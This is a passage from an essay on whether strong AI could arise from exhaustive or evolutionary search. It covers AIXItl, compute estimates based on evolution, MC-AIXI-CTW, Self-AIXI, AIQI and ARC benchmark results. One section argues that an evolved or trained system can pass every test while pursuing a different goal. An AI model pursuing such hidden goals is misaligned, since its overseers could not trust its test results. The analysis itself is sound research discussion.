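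AIXItl pulls the lever because 10 is more than 2, then rests because 1 is more than 0. It earns a total of 1, whereas S alone would have earned 10 and T alone 2. Yet AIXItl's claims are at least as high as those of S and T in both cycles, so by Hutter's definition it is effectively at least as intelligent as both. Theorem 14 ranks agents by their claims, and AIXItl's claim of 10 was too high, even though S's was correct.

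This can't happen if the list contains policies that claim nearly the best achievable value in every cycle. After the lever in the example, one of them would claim almost 10 and press the button. Hutter shows that policies with provable claims can get as close to the best value as we like if they have enough time. He therefore stated in a short 2001 paper, *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, that AIXItl converges to AIXI's behaviour as all three limits grow. In 2003 he wrote more cautiously that he expected this to be true "in some sense".

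### If strong AI is a program

AIXItl is the clearest argument that exhaustive search could produce strong AI. Suppose some program of length *l* that takes *t* steps per cycle is a strong AI. AIXItl tries all programs within these limits, so it should find that program or a better one. Hutter concludes that if a Turing machine can outperform human intelligence, AIXItl will too, within the same time up to a very large constant factor. *Unbounded analysis* similarly claims that a simple Python program of this general type should behave superintelligently if it has enough computing power, but only if the agent is walled off from its environment and doesn't have to modify itself.

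Hutter calls the assumption that a sufficiently powerful computer can behave intelligently the very basis of AI. Anyone who thinks strong AI is possible on an ordinary computer has to accept this assumption. Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Lucas have used Gödel's theorem to argue against it, but Hutter sees loopholes in their argument.

The step from the premise to the conclusion is weaker, because Theorem 14 covers only policies that come with provable claims, and a program can be a strong AI without making any. For example, a program could drive as well as an experienced human but always claim a value of 0. AIXItl would rank it below any bad driver that provably claims a small positive value.

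Adding modest claims to the program wouldn't necessarily help, because of how AIXItl measures value. Suppose the camera and other sensors have so far delivered a million bits. One possible environment stores them all in its code and then gives the maximum reward forever, whatever the agent does. Every policy can claim the value of this environment, which has a weight of about 2^−1,000,000. Suppose a policy that drives badly finds a program of 900,000 bits that reproduces the same data, and proves that it would earn a tenth of the maximum reward there. Its claim is 2^100,000 ÷ 10 times as high. Shortening its explanation by one bit doubles a policy's claim, so earning ten times the reward by driving better raises the claim only as much as saving a little more than three bits. The winner may therefore be the policy that has found the shortest provable explanation of its past, even if it drives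 badly.

The good driver could also use that explanation. A combined policy would need to be long enough to contain both the driving skill and the explanation, and have enough time to run them. It would also need a proof of how well it drives in the explained world. If such a policy fits within the limits, AIXItl has to match its claim. But these limits could be far larger than the original *l* and *t*, so the factor of 2^*l* doesn't measure the gap in computation between a strong AI and an AIXItl that equals it.

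We could instead raise all the limits until AIXItl comes close to AIXI. For any particular decision, some finite limits would bring the claims close enough to the best value. But Leike and Hutter's result about near-optimal agents implies that, for some universal machines, no program could work out in advance which limits are sufficient.

Coming close to AIXI also doesn't guarantee competence. With the dogmatic prior described above, a policy that presses the right button can't justify as high a claim as one that stays with the left button, even if the right button in fact gives a reward every time. A strong AI on the list that recognized this would have no way to win the vote.

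The argument supports a narrower conclusion than Hutter's remark. If some program acts like a strong AI and can justify its actions with high provable claims, under a prior that suits our world, a finite search can find actions with claims at least as high. If the list also contains policies that keep up such claims in every cycle, the switching problem disappears and the agent should perform about as well as claimed. Strong AI by brute force remains a coherent possibility, because the argument doesn't require the designer to understand how the successful program works.

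As with AIXI, the designer has to supply the rewards. If every percept came with a reward of 0, every provable claim would be at most 0, and AIXItl would have no basis for choosing one policy over another.

### A finite computation that no computer could run

gjm, the reader who criticised Yudkowsky's comparison with chess, also objected that chess requires a finite amount of computation and Solomonoff's method an infinite amount. A sceptic could tell Solomonoff that no possible technology would ever run his method. Poe had no such reply to Shannon. The objection applies equally to AIXI.

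In the comments on Yudkowsky's dialogue, gjm distinguished six stages in solving a problem:

- having no idea how to do it
- having a method that needs infinite computation
- needing a finite but unimaginably large amount
- needing a computer the size of the universe
- needing a few orders of magnitude more than we have
- needing a realistic amount

gjm suggested that each step might be about as big an advance as the others. By this measure, AIXI takes the problem from the first stage to the second, and AIXItl from the second to the third. AIXItl therefore answers part of the objection, since a large enough ordinary computer would complete every cycle.

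AIXItl's finiteness may make no practical difference. Arbital's *Unphysically large finite computer* lists AIXItl as an example of a finite computation that could never fit into our universe. It estimates that we might get 10^100 computations out of the universe by being clever, and treats anything vastly larger as practically equivalent to infinite computation. If a strong AI fitted into a single megabyte, 2^*l* would have about 2.4 million digits.

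Arbital adds that a finite version can still be worth having because infinities create their own mathematical problems. For example, Soares's precommitment game needs a player that can exist in a computable world.

Shannon's exhaustive chess search still has two advantages over AIXItl. It is finite and gives perfect play, while AIXItl may choose differently from AIXI at any given setting of its limits. Shannon's method also remains useful when we limit it to a few moves, but AIXItl doesn't scale down this way. With 10^100 computations, AIXItl could search proofs of only about 315 bits, or 39 bytes, which leaves hardly any room even to state which policy the proof is about.

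Hutter was more hopeful about very small problems. He noted in 2001 that people had used Levin search successfully even though it has the same factor of 2^*l*, so AIXItl might work in toy environments such as the prisoner's dilemma. But Levin search only has to check answers and, unlike AIXItl, doesn't need a list of proofs before it starts. Hutter wrote that AIXItl had moved the larger problem to a different level and was "in no way, a solution", although he considered reducing AI to questions about computation to be real progress.

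## Repeating evolution by computer

AIXItl would need far more computation than the universe could supply, but natural selection has already produced intelligence without foresight or any understanding of it. Organisms that happen to do well leave more offspring, the offspring differ slightly at random, and the cycle repeats. No other blind search is known to have led to general intelligence. Computer scientists imitate natural selection with evolutionary algorithms, which score a population of candidate programs on a test and fill the next generation with altered copies of the best. One route to strong AI would be to run such an algorithm on the scale of life on Earth.

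Natural selection can't have worked by trying every genome. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) cite a very rough estimate that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived. Even 10^40 trials would only be enough to try every string of about 133 bits, and the human genome contains about six billion bits.

A search can succeed in relatively few trials if partial successes count. Suppose a test scores strings of 100 bits by how many of them match a hidden target. Someone who flips each bit in turn, keeping only the changes that raise the score, will reach the target after at most 100 flips. If the test reveals only whether all 100 bits are right, the search may take up to 2^100 tries. The prospects for repeating evolution by computer depend largely on whether partial steps toward intelligence raise the score, as in the first test, or only the complete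 result does, as in the second.

### From evolution to AI in three premises

The roboticist Hans Moravec compared intelligence to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before people built aircraft. Shulman and Bostrom turn the reasoning into an explicit argument:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is not extremely hard for an evolutionary process.
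3. Computers will before long be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, as much search as evolution carried out.
4. Therefore, evolutionary algorithms will before long produce systems with human-level intelligence.

Nobody in this debate disputes the first premise. The second depends on how we should reason from the fact that we exist, and the third depends on computing power.

Another version replaces the third premise with the claim that engineers won't find it extremely difficult to do what evolution did blindly. This version doesn't require an estimate of computing power, but it needs separate evidence that engineers are good at such problems. Shulman and Bostrom point out that someone optimistic enough about engineers wouldn't need the argument from evolution.

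### Counting neurons and worms

Shulman and Bostrom based their estimate on the number of neurons alive at any time. There are about 10^19 insects, and if each has 100,000 neurons, as a fruit fly does, that makes 10^24 neurons. Shulman and Bostrom multiplied this by ten to allow for all other animals.

A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps on decimal numbers) per second of simulated activity. Models that treat groups of neurons as units might need only one operation per neuron, and the most detailed models about ten billion. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the simulation must also run a billion times faster than real time. Multiplying these figures gives 10^34 to 10^44 operations per second. Shulman and Bostrom print the lower figure as 10^31, which doesn't follow from their inputs, and Bostrom repeated the printed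 range in *Superintelligence* (2014). The fastest supercomputer in their comparison performed 10^16 operations per second. They concluded that even another century of progress at the usual rate, a factor of ten every 6.7 years, wouldn't close the gap.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made a similar estimate for transformative AI, meaning software with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. She assumed that the typical ancestor over the whole period was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm. Her estimate has three factors:

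- 10^16 seconds since the first neurons, or very roughly 600 million years
- 10^21 creatures alive at any time
- 10^4 operations per second in each creature's nervous system

The product is 10^41 operations, which is 200 trillion times the estimate of 5 × 10^26 for one large training run in the table of search budgets above. If the largest runs keep growing by a factor of four per year, they will reach 10^41 operations in about 24 years. But this growth depends partly on companies spending more each year, so it may well stop sooner. Forecasts can also be too low. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports a 2025 review which found that Cotra had underestimated the annual growth in effective compute, a measure that also counts improvements in algorithms.

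Cotra treated 10^41 operations mainly as a cautious upper estimate. She thought there was about a 90% chance that this much computation or less would be enough with the methods of 2020, but only a 10% chance that as much would be needed as evolution used. One of her reasons was AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. Training it took about 10^23 operations, fewer than she estimated all animal brains together perform in one second. If training were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should be no more capable than the earliest jellyfish-like animals.

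An engineer could also avoid much of the waste in natural selection. Evolution often selected against larger brains because they use more energy and take longer to mature. Much of natural selection also went into contests such as the one between parasites and immune systems, and the same lethal mutations keep recurring. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that avoiding such waste could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but admit they have no good basis for choosing between these figures. This uncertainty is far larger than the gap between Cotra's estimate and current training runs.

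### Simulating the world around the brains

Both estimates cover only nervous systems. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objected that evolution worked on animals in a complex environment, and that a computer would have to simulate that environment too. He thought the resulting error could be many orders of magnitude, but didn't know how many.

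*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects estimates of the computation needed to simulate the environment. The recommended hardware for the video game Minecraft performs about 5 × 10^11 operations per second. Running the game for a billion years would take about 5 × 10^27 operations, and a simulation of the Earth's atmosphere would take about 4 × 10^29. Both amounts are negligible compared with 10^41.

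But these figures are for one copy of the simulation. Cotra's estimate allows each creature only 10,000 operations per second for its nervous system, so the environment will make up most of the total unless it takes less computation than that per creature. If every creature needed as much computation as one game of Minecraft, the total would be about 5 × 10^48 operations. The total would be lower if creatures could share a world, but higher if that world were richer.

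At the other extreme, a blogger called Meandering Moose estimated the computation needed to simulate every atom in ten billion people, then multiplied by a million to cover other life and the environment, which gave 10^60 operations. Ahuja and Schmidt think this is too low for such a simulation because it allows only one operation per atom per second.

Ege Erdil started from the energy that the Earth receives from the sun and the minimum energy that computation requires. After allowing for inefficiency, he arrived at 10^45 operations. Ahuja and Schmidt used the efficiency of real bodies and brains instead and got 2 × 10^40 to 6 × 10^40. These are upper bounds on the computation that living things could have carried out. A simulation could need more operations, because imitating a physical process on a computer can take more energy than the process itself.

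| Estimate | Total operations | Multiple of the training run | Years of fourfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, nervous systems | 10^41 | 2 × 10^14 | 24 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, cheapest neuron model | 3 × 10^41 | 6 × 10^14 | 25 |
| Erdil, energy from the sun | 10^45 | 2 × 10^18 | 30 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, most detailed model | 3 × 10^51 | 6 × 10^24 | 41 |
| Meandering Moose, atoms | 10^60 | 2 × 10^33 | 55 |

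Shulman and Bostrom doubt that an environment closely resembling nature is the best one for evolving intelligence. They expect more from an artificial environment that directly rewards abstract reasoning and problem solving. Letting evolved programs control robots in the real world would avoid the need to simulate an environment, but robots can't run faster than real time, so important stages of evolution might take millions of years.

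However, every simplification in an artificial environment weakens the argument, because evolution's success shows only that one particular world was sufficient. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours looking for the simplest world in which intelligence might evolve and gave up. They noticed that they had stopped estimating what evolution had needed and were guessing what might be enough.

### Why our own existence is weak evidence

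The second premise does not follow from the first, even though evolution did produce us. Shulman and Bostrom compare a case where intelligence evolves on most planets with life to one where it evolves on only one in 10^1000 of them. In both cases, every civilisation that looks into its past will find that evolution succeeded on its planet, because the planets where it failed have nobody to look. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

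Philosophers disagree about how to correct for it. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You know this and find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from all the people who exist. You were certain to be in one of these rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1% chance if it landed tails, so heads is now 100 times as likely as tails. If you add the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for possibilities with more people. Tails was then 100 times as likely as heads before you saw your room number, so the two effects cancel and the odds are even.

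The self-indication assumption strongly favors the hypothesis that observers like us evolve easily. Easy evolution would produce about 10^1000 times as many of them, so the assumption makes it 10^1000 times as likely as hard evolution, and almost no evidence could outweigh this. But the same reasoning makes us certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us if we give that idea any chance. Anyone who finds this too much to conclude without empirical evidence has to look at the evolutionary record.

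### Octopuses, crows and hard steps

Under the self-sampling assumption, we should expect to find that everything necessary for our intelligence evolved at least once, but we have no such reason to expect it to have evolved twice. Octopuses developed large nervous systems, good memories and tool use separately from us, since our last common ancestor was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows and elephants also became intelligent on separate branches, and a crow named Betty bent a wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Getting from simple nervous systems to this level therefore can't have required extraordinary luck each time.

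Shulman lists three readings of this evidence in a set of slides. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve, the last stretch from crows or chimpanzees to humans may be hard, or the worm-like ancestor may have had, by luck, a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend. We can't tell from the animals alone which is right. The absence of other human-level species doesn't help much either, because the first such species may prevent others from evolving, as humans may have done by wiping out their closest relatives.

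The timing of evolution provides separate evidence. Shulman and Bostrom use a model by the physicist Brandon Carter and the economist Robin Hanson, in which intelligence requires several hard steps in sequence. A step is hard if it would usually take longer than the planet stays habitable. The chance of completing *n* such steps by time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*ⁿ.

The Earth has existed for about 4.5 billion years and may remain habitable for another 1.1 billion, so humans appeared after about 80% of the available time. Among planets where intelligence evolves at all, the share where it appears this early is about 0.8ⁿ, where n is the number of hard steps required. This share is 80% for one hard step, 21% for seven, and about one in five billion for 100. Our ancestors could have passed a few hard steps by luck, but are very unlikely to have passed hundreds that way. The model also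 implies that at most one hard step occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

The weakness of this argument is that the model limits the number of hard steps but not how hard each one is. Hanson imagines people who have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only from those who succeed. For those people, a lock that usually takes 100 hours will have taken about as long as one that usually takes a million years, because anyone slower ran out of time. Similarly, a single step with odds of one in 10^1000 would fit the timing of evolution.

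Such a step matters less if it came before nervous systems, because an engineer who starts with simulated neurons doesn't have to repeat the origin of life. I think this is the best reply to the selection effect, but it's incomplete, because neurons may have evolved only once and the simplified models of them could lack something important.

Bad luck would also increase the computation required. Ahuja and Schmidt report Erdil's estimate that selection effects add at most six orders of magnitude. The increase could be this small even in one of Hanson's scenarios, which has about one expanding civilisation per 10^20 planets. If six hard steps are responsible for that rarity, the chance of success grows with the sixth power of time, so one simulation that ran about 2,200 times as long would be roughly as likely to succeed as 10^20 separate ones combined.

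### Hutter's worry about our genes

Hutter raises a different problem, which would remain even if evolution had not been especially lucky. It concerns Ω, the probability that a universal machine fed with coin tosses will halt. Anyone who knew the first *n* binary digits of Ω could settle the halting problem for every program of up to *n* bits. They would run all programs side by side and add up the weights of those that halt, until the total reached the known digits. Any program of at most *n* bits still running at that point would never halt, because its weight would push the total above Ω.

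A few thousand digits of Ω would thus be enough to answer an enormous number of questions, including many in mathematics. But the time needed to calculate *n* digits grows faster than any computable function of *n*. Hutter suggests that evolution, with its huge computing power, could have stored something like Ω in our genes, where it now guides human reasoning. If so, even a clever short algorithm might take far too long to reach our level. We could copy the information from our genes or brains into an AI, but Hutter thinks the important part of a theory of AI would still be missing.

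It seems unlikely that our genes contain digits of Ω. Natural selection can favour a digit only if it affects how many offspring a creature leaves, and whether a program halts after a trillion years almost never does. It is more plausible that our genes contain many useful shortcuts that took hundreds of millions of years of trial and error to find and that nobody can derive quickly from first principles. The genome can hold only 750 megabytes, but that is still far too much for an exhaustive search to try every possible sequence.

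### Reproduction and what people want

Hutter describes the biological goal of animals and humans as surviving and spreading. This matches how natural selection worked, since genes became common if they helped their carriers leave descendants, but it doesn't match what people pursue. Many couples use contraception, and few men try to donate to as many sperm banks as possible, although this would be a cheap way to have many children.

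Our distant ancestors couldn't have aimed to spread their genes, because they didn't know genes existed. They instead evolved hunger, sexual desire, affection for children and a concern for status, which usually led to descendants in the conditions of the time. People pursue many of these things for their own sake. They still desired sex after contraception separated it from reproduction.

Any search that tests only performance can leave a gap of this kind. One creature might want descendants and know that food will help it have them, while another simply likes sweet things. If ripe fruit is the only sweet thing around, both gather fruit and do equally well, so no performance test in that environment can distinguish them. In a city full of sweet shops, the second creature would ruin its health by eating too many sweets. Its design is also simpler because it requires no knowledge of heredity,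 so a search that starts with short programs would probably find it first.

AIXItl doesn't hand over control in this way, because it compares the provable claims of its policies again in every cycle, whereas an evolved agent keeps whatever goals it has when the search ends. The computational savings that Shulman and Bostrom describe could make this problem worse, since they depend partly on selecting agents by tests of reasoning instead of survival. High scores on such tests would reveal little about the winner's goals, as the orthogonality thesis suggests.

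Evolution may be a poor analogy for the way people train AI, though. A genome of six billion bits can't specify the strength of each of the 10^14 or more connections in a human brain, so natural selection could influence adult goals only indirectly, through instincts and learning. Training adjusts a network's connections directly. Designers can also anticipate new situations, such as a sweet shop, include them in the tests, and retrain a system that fails. Natural selection couldn't act on people's responses to contraception before it was invented, and only a few generations have passed since it became widespread.

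These advantages could make the gap much smaller. But designers still have to think of the situations in which a wrong goal would lead to different behaviour, and a system can pass every test they think of while pursuing a different goal. The objection is also weaker against the proposal to repeat evolution. The designers could choose better tests than nature did, but if the algorithm again selected inherited designs for brains that learn, it would influence the brains' goals as indirectly as evolution did.

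## Working approximations of AIXI and search guided by learning

Nobody has run AIXItl or repeated evolution by computer, but people have built working agents from AIXI's formula by replacing the two parts that require the most computation, weighing every program and searching every possible future. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011) replaced the programs with a family of simple statistical models and the full search with random samples of possible futures. They presented the result as the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI. It is usually called MC-AIXI-CTW, after Monte Carlo search and context tree weighting.

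### Context trees in place of all programs

MC-AIXI-CTW predicts each bit of its input from the bits just before it, using models called prediction suffix trees. One tree might use only the last bit, while another might use the last bit if it was 1 but the last two if it was 0. For each context, meaning the particular bits a tree uses to make a prediction, the agent counts how many zeros (*a*) and ones (*b*) have followed it. It then estimates the probability that the next bit is 1 as (*b* + ½) / (*a* + *b* + 1). After four ones and no zeros, the estimate is 4.5/5, or 90%.

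Nobody knows in advance which tree suits an unknown environment, so the agent averages over all trees up to a maximum depth. Larger trees start with less weight because each extra bit in a tree's description halves its initial weight, as in the universal prior.

Suppose the data are 010101010 and the maximum depth is one. There are two trees, one that ignores the past and one that uses the last bit, and each starts with a weight of ½. The first bit serves only as context. The tree that ignores the past gives the other eight bits a probability of about 0.107%. The tree that uses the last bit soon learns that 0 follows 1 and 1 follows 0, so it gives them about 7.5%. It now has 70 times the weight of the first tree, and the combined forecast gives the next bit an 89% chance of being 1.

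At a maximum depth of five there are already 458,330 trees, and the experiments used depths of 32 to 96. Context tree weighting, an existing method for predicting bits, avoids listing them. It stores one large tree of counts and calculates a value P at every branching point:

P = ½ × (probability of the data from the counts here) + ½ × P(left branch) × P(right branch)

The first half covers the trees that stop at this point, and the second covers those that continue. At the root, P equals the weighted sum over all the trees. A new bit affects only one path through the tree, so a depth of 96 requires 97 updates. The trees share so many parts that the agent can get exactly the same answer as an exhaustive calculation without examining each tree separately.

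Arbitrary programs don't share parts in this way, and excluding them greatly limits what the method can predict. Take the earlier example of a program that prints 01 five hundred times and then only zeros. No tree of depth 96 can predict the change, because the 96 bits before it are the same as they were hundreds of digits earlier.

Veness and colleagues prove that the predictions converge on the true probabilities if those probabilities depend only on a fixed number of recent cycles and the rules never change. The agent should also approach the best possible average reward if it can always recover from its mistakes, though they admit their argument for this is not completely rigorous.

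### Sampled futures in place of all futures

Full planning would be infeasible even in tic-tac-toe. There are nine actions and 19,683 ways to fill the board with noughts, crosses and blanks. To plan nine cycles ahead, an agent that didn't know the rules would have to consider (9 × 19,683)⁹ futures, or about 1.7 × 10⁴⁷, even without counting different rewards.

MC-AIXI-CTW instead runs a limited number of simulations before each action, using a version of a method that had worked well in computer Go. Each simulation has four steps:

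1. Start from the present and move through the futures sampled so far, choosing promising actions and drawing each percept at random from the context trees' forecast.
2. On reaching a future that is not yet in the search tree, add it.
3. From there, act at random until the horizon and add up the rewards.
4. Update the average reward of every action along the way.

In the first step, the most "promising" action is the one with the highest sum of its average simulated reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a bonus of C × √(ln *T* / *n*). Here *T* is the number of simulations that have reached this point, *n* is the number that tried this action, and C is a constant. Suppose C is 1 and left has averaged 0.6 over 90 simulations, while right has averaged 0.3 over ten. The sums are 0.83 for left and 0.98 for right, so the next simulation tries right. Each further try of right shrinks its bonus,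 so if it keeps doing badly, most simulations go back to left.

With enough simulations, the averages converge on the values a full search would find with the same forecasts. The agent can stop at any time and take the action with the best average so far. AIXItl, by contrast, must finish its search for proofs before it can act.

### Eight small games and Pac-Man

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on eight small games without telling it the rules, so it had to learn how to play from strings of bits. In one game, a tiger waits behind one of two doors and a pot of gold behind the other. The agent's reward is −100 for opening the tiger's door, 10 for finding the gold, and −1 for listening, which indicates the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. If the agent listens once and opens the door that seems safe, the average reward for opening it is −6.5. If it listens twice and gets the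 same answer, the average rises to about 6.7.

During the learning phase, the agent took many actions at random. It then played 5,000 cycles without random exploration. The table lists the amounts of experience and search that brought it close to the best possible performance.

| Game | Cycles of experience | Simulations per action | Seconds per action | Average reward per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
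| Four-cell maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

The rewards aren't comparable between games. In Kuhn poker, the best possible average against this opponent is 1/18, or about 0.056. In tic-tac-toe, where the opponent moved at random, a win earned a reward of 2 and took at least three cycles, so no player could average more than 0.67 per cycle.

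The agent matched or beat two rival learning algorithms in every game where a comparison was possible. But it used half a million cycles of practice to beat a random opponent at tic-tac-toe, which is a lot for such an easy task.

Veness and colleagues also replaced the search tree with a simpler planner that averaged random continuations after each possible first action. The scores barely changed in most games. The exception was the extended tiger game, where the agent has to listen while seated, stand up, and then open a door. Its average score there fell from 3.97 to −0.97, about what an agent would get by listening forever. The other games mainly tested whether the agent had learned an accurate model, so they are weak evidence about its ability to plan.

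The largest test was a version of Pac-Man with about 10^60 possible states, in which the agent could see only its immediate surroundings. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts. It hadn't learned to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes moved erratically in long, empty corridors. Its score was still improving with more experience and search, which made Veness and colleagues optimistic about larger problems.

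They also named two obstacles. The first is that the agent needs a prohibitive amount of experience when only a large tree predicts well, so they thought it unrealistic to expect it to handle real images or sound. A black-and-white 10-by-10-pixel image already has 100 bits, more than the 96 bits of context in the Pac-Man test. The trees also keep separate counts for separate contexts, so if an object moves by one pixel, the agent may have to learn about it again.

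The second obstacle is exploration. Unlike AIXI, MC-AIXI-CTW can't plan far enough ahead to calculate how useful most information will be. It planned only two to twelve cycles ahead in the small games, so Veness and colleagues had to make it take random actions. In the tiger game, 99% of its actions were random at the start.

They suggested using richer kinds of context and learned policies for the simulations. But Genewein and colleagues still describe scalable practical algorithms as elusive, and add that universal AI theory has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI.

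### Self-AIXI

Researchers later studied how much of AIXI's planning an agent could replace with learning. Programs such as AlphaZero, which learned Go and chess by playing itself, had already combined planning and learning by training a network to suggest moves that a search would otherwise have to find. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, Catt, Grau and colleagues (2023) describe Self-AIXI, an agent that learns to predict its own actions as well as its environment.

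Self-AIXI starts with a mixture of policies and gives more weight to those that predict its actions well. To evaluate an action, it estimates the reward it would collect by taking that action now and then acting as it predicts it will. It takes the action with the highest estimate. AIXI instead assumes that it will make the best choice at every later step, so it has to search for those choices.

Suppose a game lasts two cycles and then starts again. Resting gives a reward of 1. Pulling a lever gives no reward, but pressing a button immediately afterwards gives 10. Given the rules, AIXI would pull the lever and then press the button. Suppose Self-AIXI is also given the rules but predicts that, after pulling the lever, it will press the button only 10% of the time and rest otherwise. It then calculates the value of pulling the lever as 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, which is less than the 2 it would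 get from resting twice, so it rests.

If the agent ever did pull the lever, it would compare 10 with 1 and press the button. It would then learn to expect this of itself. Once it expected to press the button with 20% probability, the lever would be worth 2.8 and the agent would start pulling it deliberately. The agent improves one step at a time, but only if something first leads it to pull the lever.

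Catt and colleagues say they prove that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI and shares its maximal score on the Legg–Hutter measure. However, Meulemans and colleagues prove that this doesn't always happen. They construct a computable environment and a universal machine for which an agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead, and predicts its own actions after that, never becomes an optimal long-term planner.

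Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, also object that the 2023 proof relied on unjustified assumptions, a point they credit to Cole Wyeth. They repair the result by making Self-AIXI act at random with a small fixed probability. Their version eventually comes within a chosen margin of optimal behaviour if the true environment and the agent's own policy are among its hypotheses.

This is another grain-of-truth requirement, which a reflective oracle can meet. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) studies Self-AIXI in that setting and suggests that the agent also resembles a human planner, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will eventually follow.

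### An agent that predicts only its returns

Self-AIXI still needs a model of its environment. Kim and Lee remove that requirement too. Their agent, AIQI, predicts its return, the discounted total of the rewards it will receive after taking a given action, without predicting what it will see along the way. Before each step, it forecasts the return for every available action and takes the one with the highest average return, though it occasionally acts at random.

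A return is known only after the rewards have arrived, so Kim and Lee use several predictors in rotation. The result of each predictor's last forecast is then available before its next turn. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discount is 10% per step, and we accept a final shortfall of 0.1. AIQI meets the conditions of their theorem if it looks 66 steps ahead, rounds returns to one of 1,000 values, rotates among 104 predictors, and acts at random once in every 1,000 steps.

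Under these conditions, AIQI's expected future reward eventually stays within 0.1 of the best possible. Kim and Lee call it the first agent without a model of its environment to have a proven result of this kind. The theorem again assumes a grain of truth, here that the hypotheses include the true distribution of the agent's own returns. Because the agent never stops taking random actions, it will eventually make a fatal mistake in a world where one is possible, a danger that Cohen and colleagues identified.

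Predicting returns also makes it harder to learn from others. Suppose AIQI learns the lever game from records of a person who pulls the lever but presses the button only 10% of the time. The average return after the lever is 1.9, so AIQI prefers to rest. An agent with a model could learn that pressing the button after the lever always gives a reward of 10, and combine the two actions. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can fail in this way even where some policy would do as well as possible, whereas AIXI succeeds whenever any policy can.

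Neither agent makes universal AI computationally practical, because both still use universal mixtures. But both results suggest that a good enough predictor could replace most of AIXI's search through possible futures.

### Networks trained on random programs

The remaining problem is how to get such a predictor. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried to train one. They ran randomly generated programs on universal Turing machines and trained neural networks to predict the output one symbol at a time. The networks included Transformers, the design behind current language models.

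The network learns its prior from the training data. Random generation produces short programs more often than long ones, so the network sees the output of short programs more often. It reduces its average error most by giving their continuations correspondingly more weight, as Solomonoff's method does. The heavy computation takes place during training, and afterwards the network needs only one pass to make a forecast.

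Grau-Moya and colleagues conclude from their experiments that such data are valuable for training and can teach networks universal prediction strategies. The theoretical guarantee applies in the limit, as the allowed program length and running time, the network's size and the amount of training data all grow. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that real networks generally only approximate the ideal predictor, because their capacity is limited and their training is imperfect, and asks how much of the guarantee still holds.

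Random sampling faces the same exponential growth in the number of programs as enumeration. A particular 110-bit program turns up about once in 10^33 samples, so no feasible training set is likely to include it. A network can predict its output only by generalising from shorter programs. This may work when the longer program combines familiar parts, but the sampling does not guarantee that it will.

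### From hand-written operations to language models on ARC

The ARC puzzles roughly measure how much guidance can shorten a search. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, introduced them in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. A candidate program is easy to test on the example pairs, as in Levin search, but a program that passes may still give the wrong output for the new grid.

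The winner of a public contest in 2020, who competed as icecuber, wrote 142 grid operations by hand and had a computer search through combinations of up to four. There are about 400 million sequences of four. The program solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles, with three guesses for each. The search was brute force, but over a very small set that a person had designed for these puzzles.

In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs for each puzzle and kept those that fitted the examples. This method scored 50% on a sample of the public puzzles and 43% on a different set that the organisers keep off the internet.

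Eight thousand candidates are only enough to try every string of about 13 bits. A Python program of 500 characters has 4,000 bits, so an unguided search would almost never produce a valid one. The language model could write valid Python and partly infer what the puzzle required.

Each doubling of the number of sampled programs still solved only about another 3% of the puzzles. At that rate, going from 50% to 98% would have taken 16 more doublings, or about 500 million programs per puzzle. Better models made that unnecessary. By July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, had verified scores of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 52 cents per puzzle, and 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

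These scores come from tests run under different conditions. The hidden puzzles and the number of guesses allowed changed after 2020, and developers have had years to train models on the public puzzles and similar ones.

The software around a model can matter just as much. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games whose rules the player must discover by acting. This is closer to how MC-AIXI-CTW was tested. The best score at release was about 0.5%. In September the ARC Prize Foundation reported 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its standard software, and 99.9% for the same model with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's context.

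### Whether scaling is brute force

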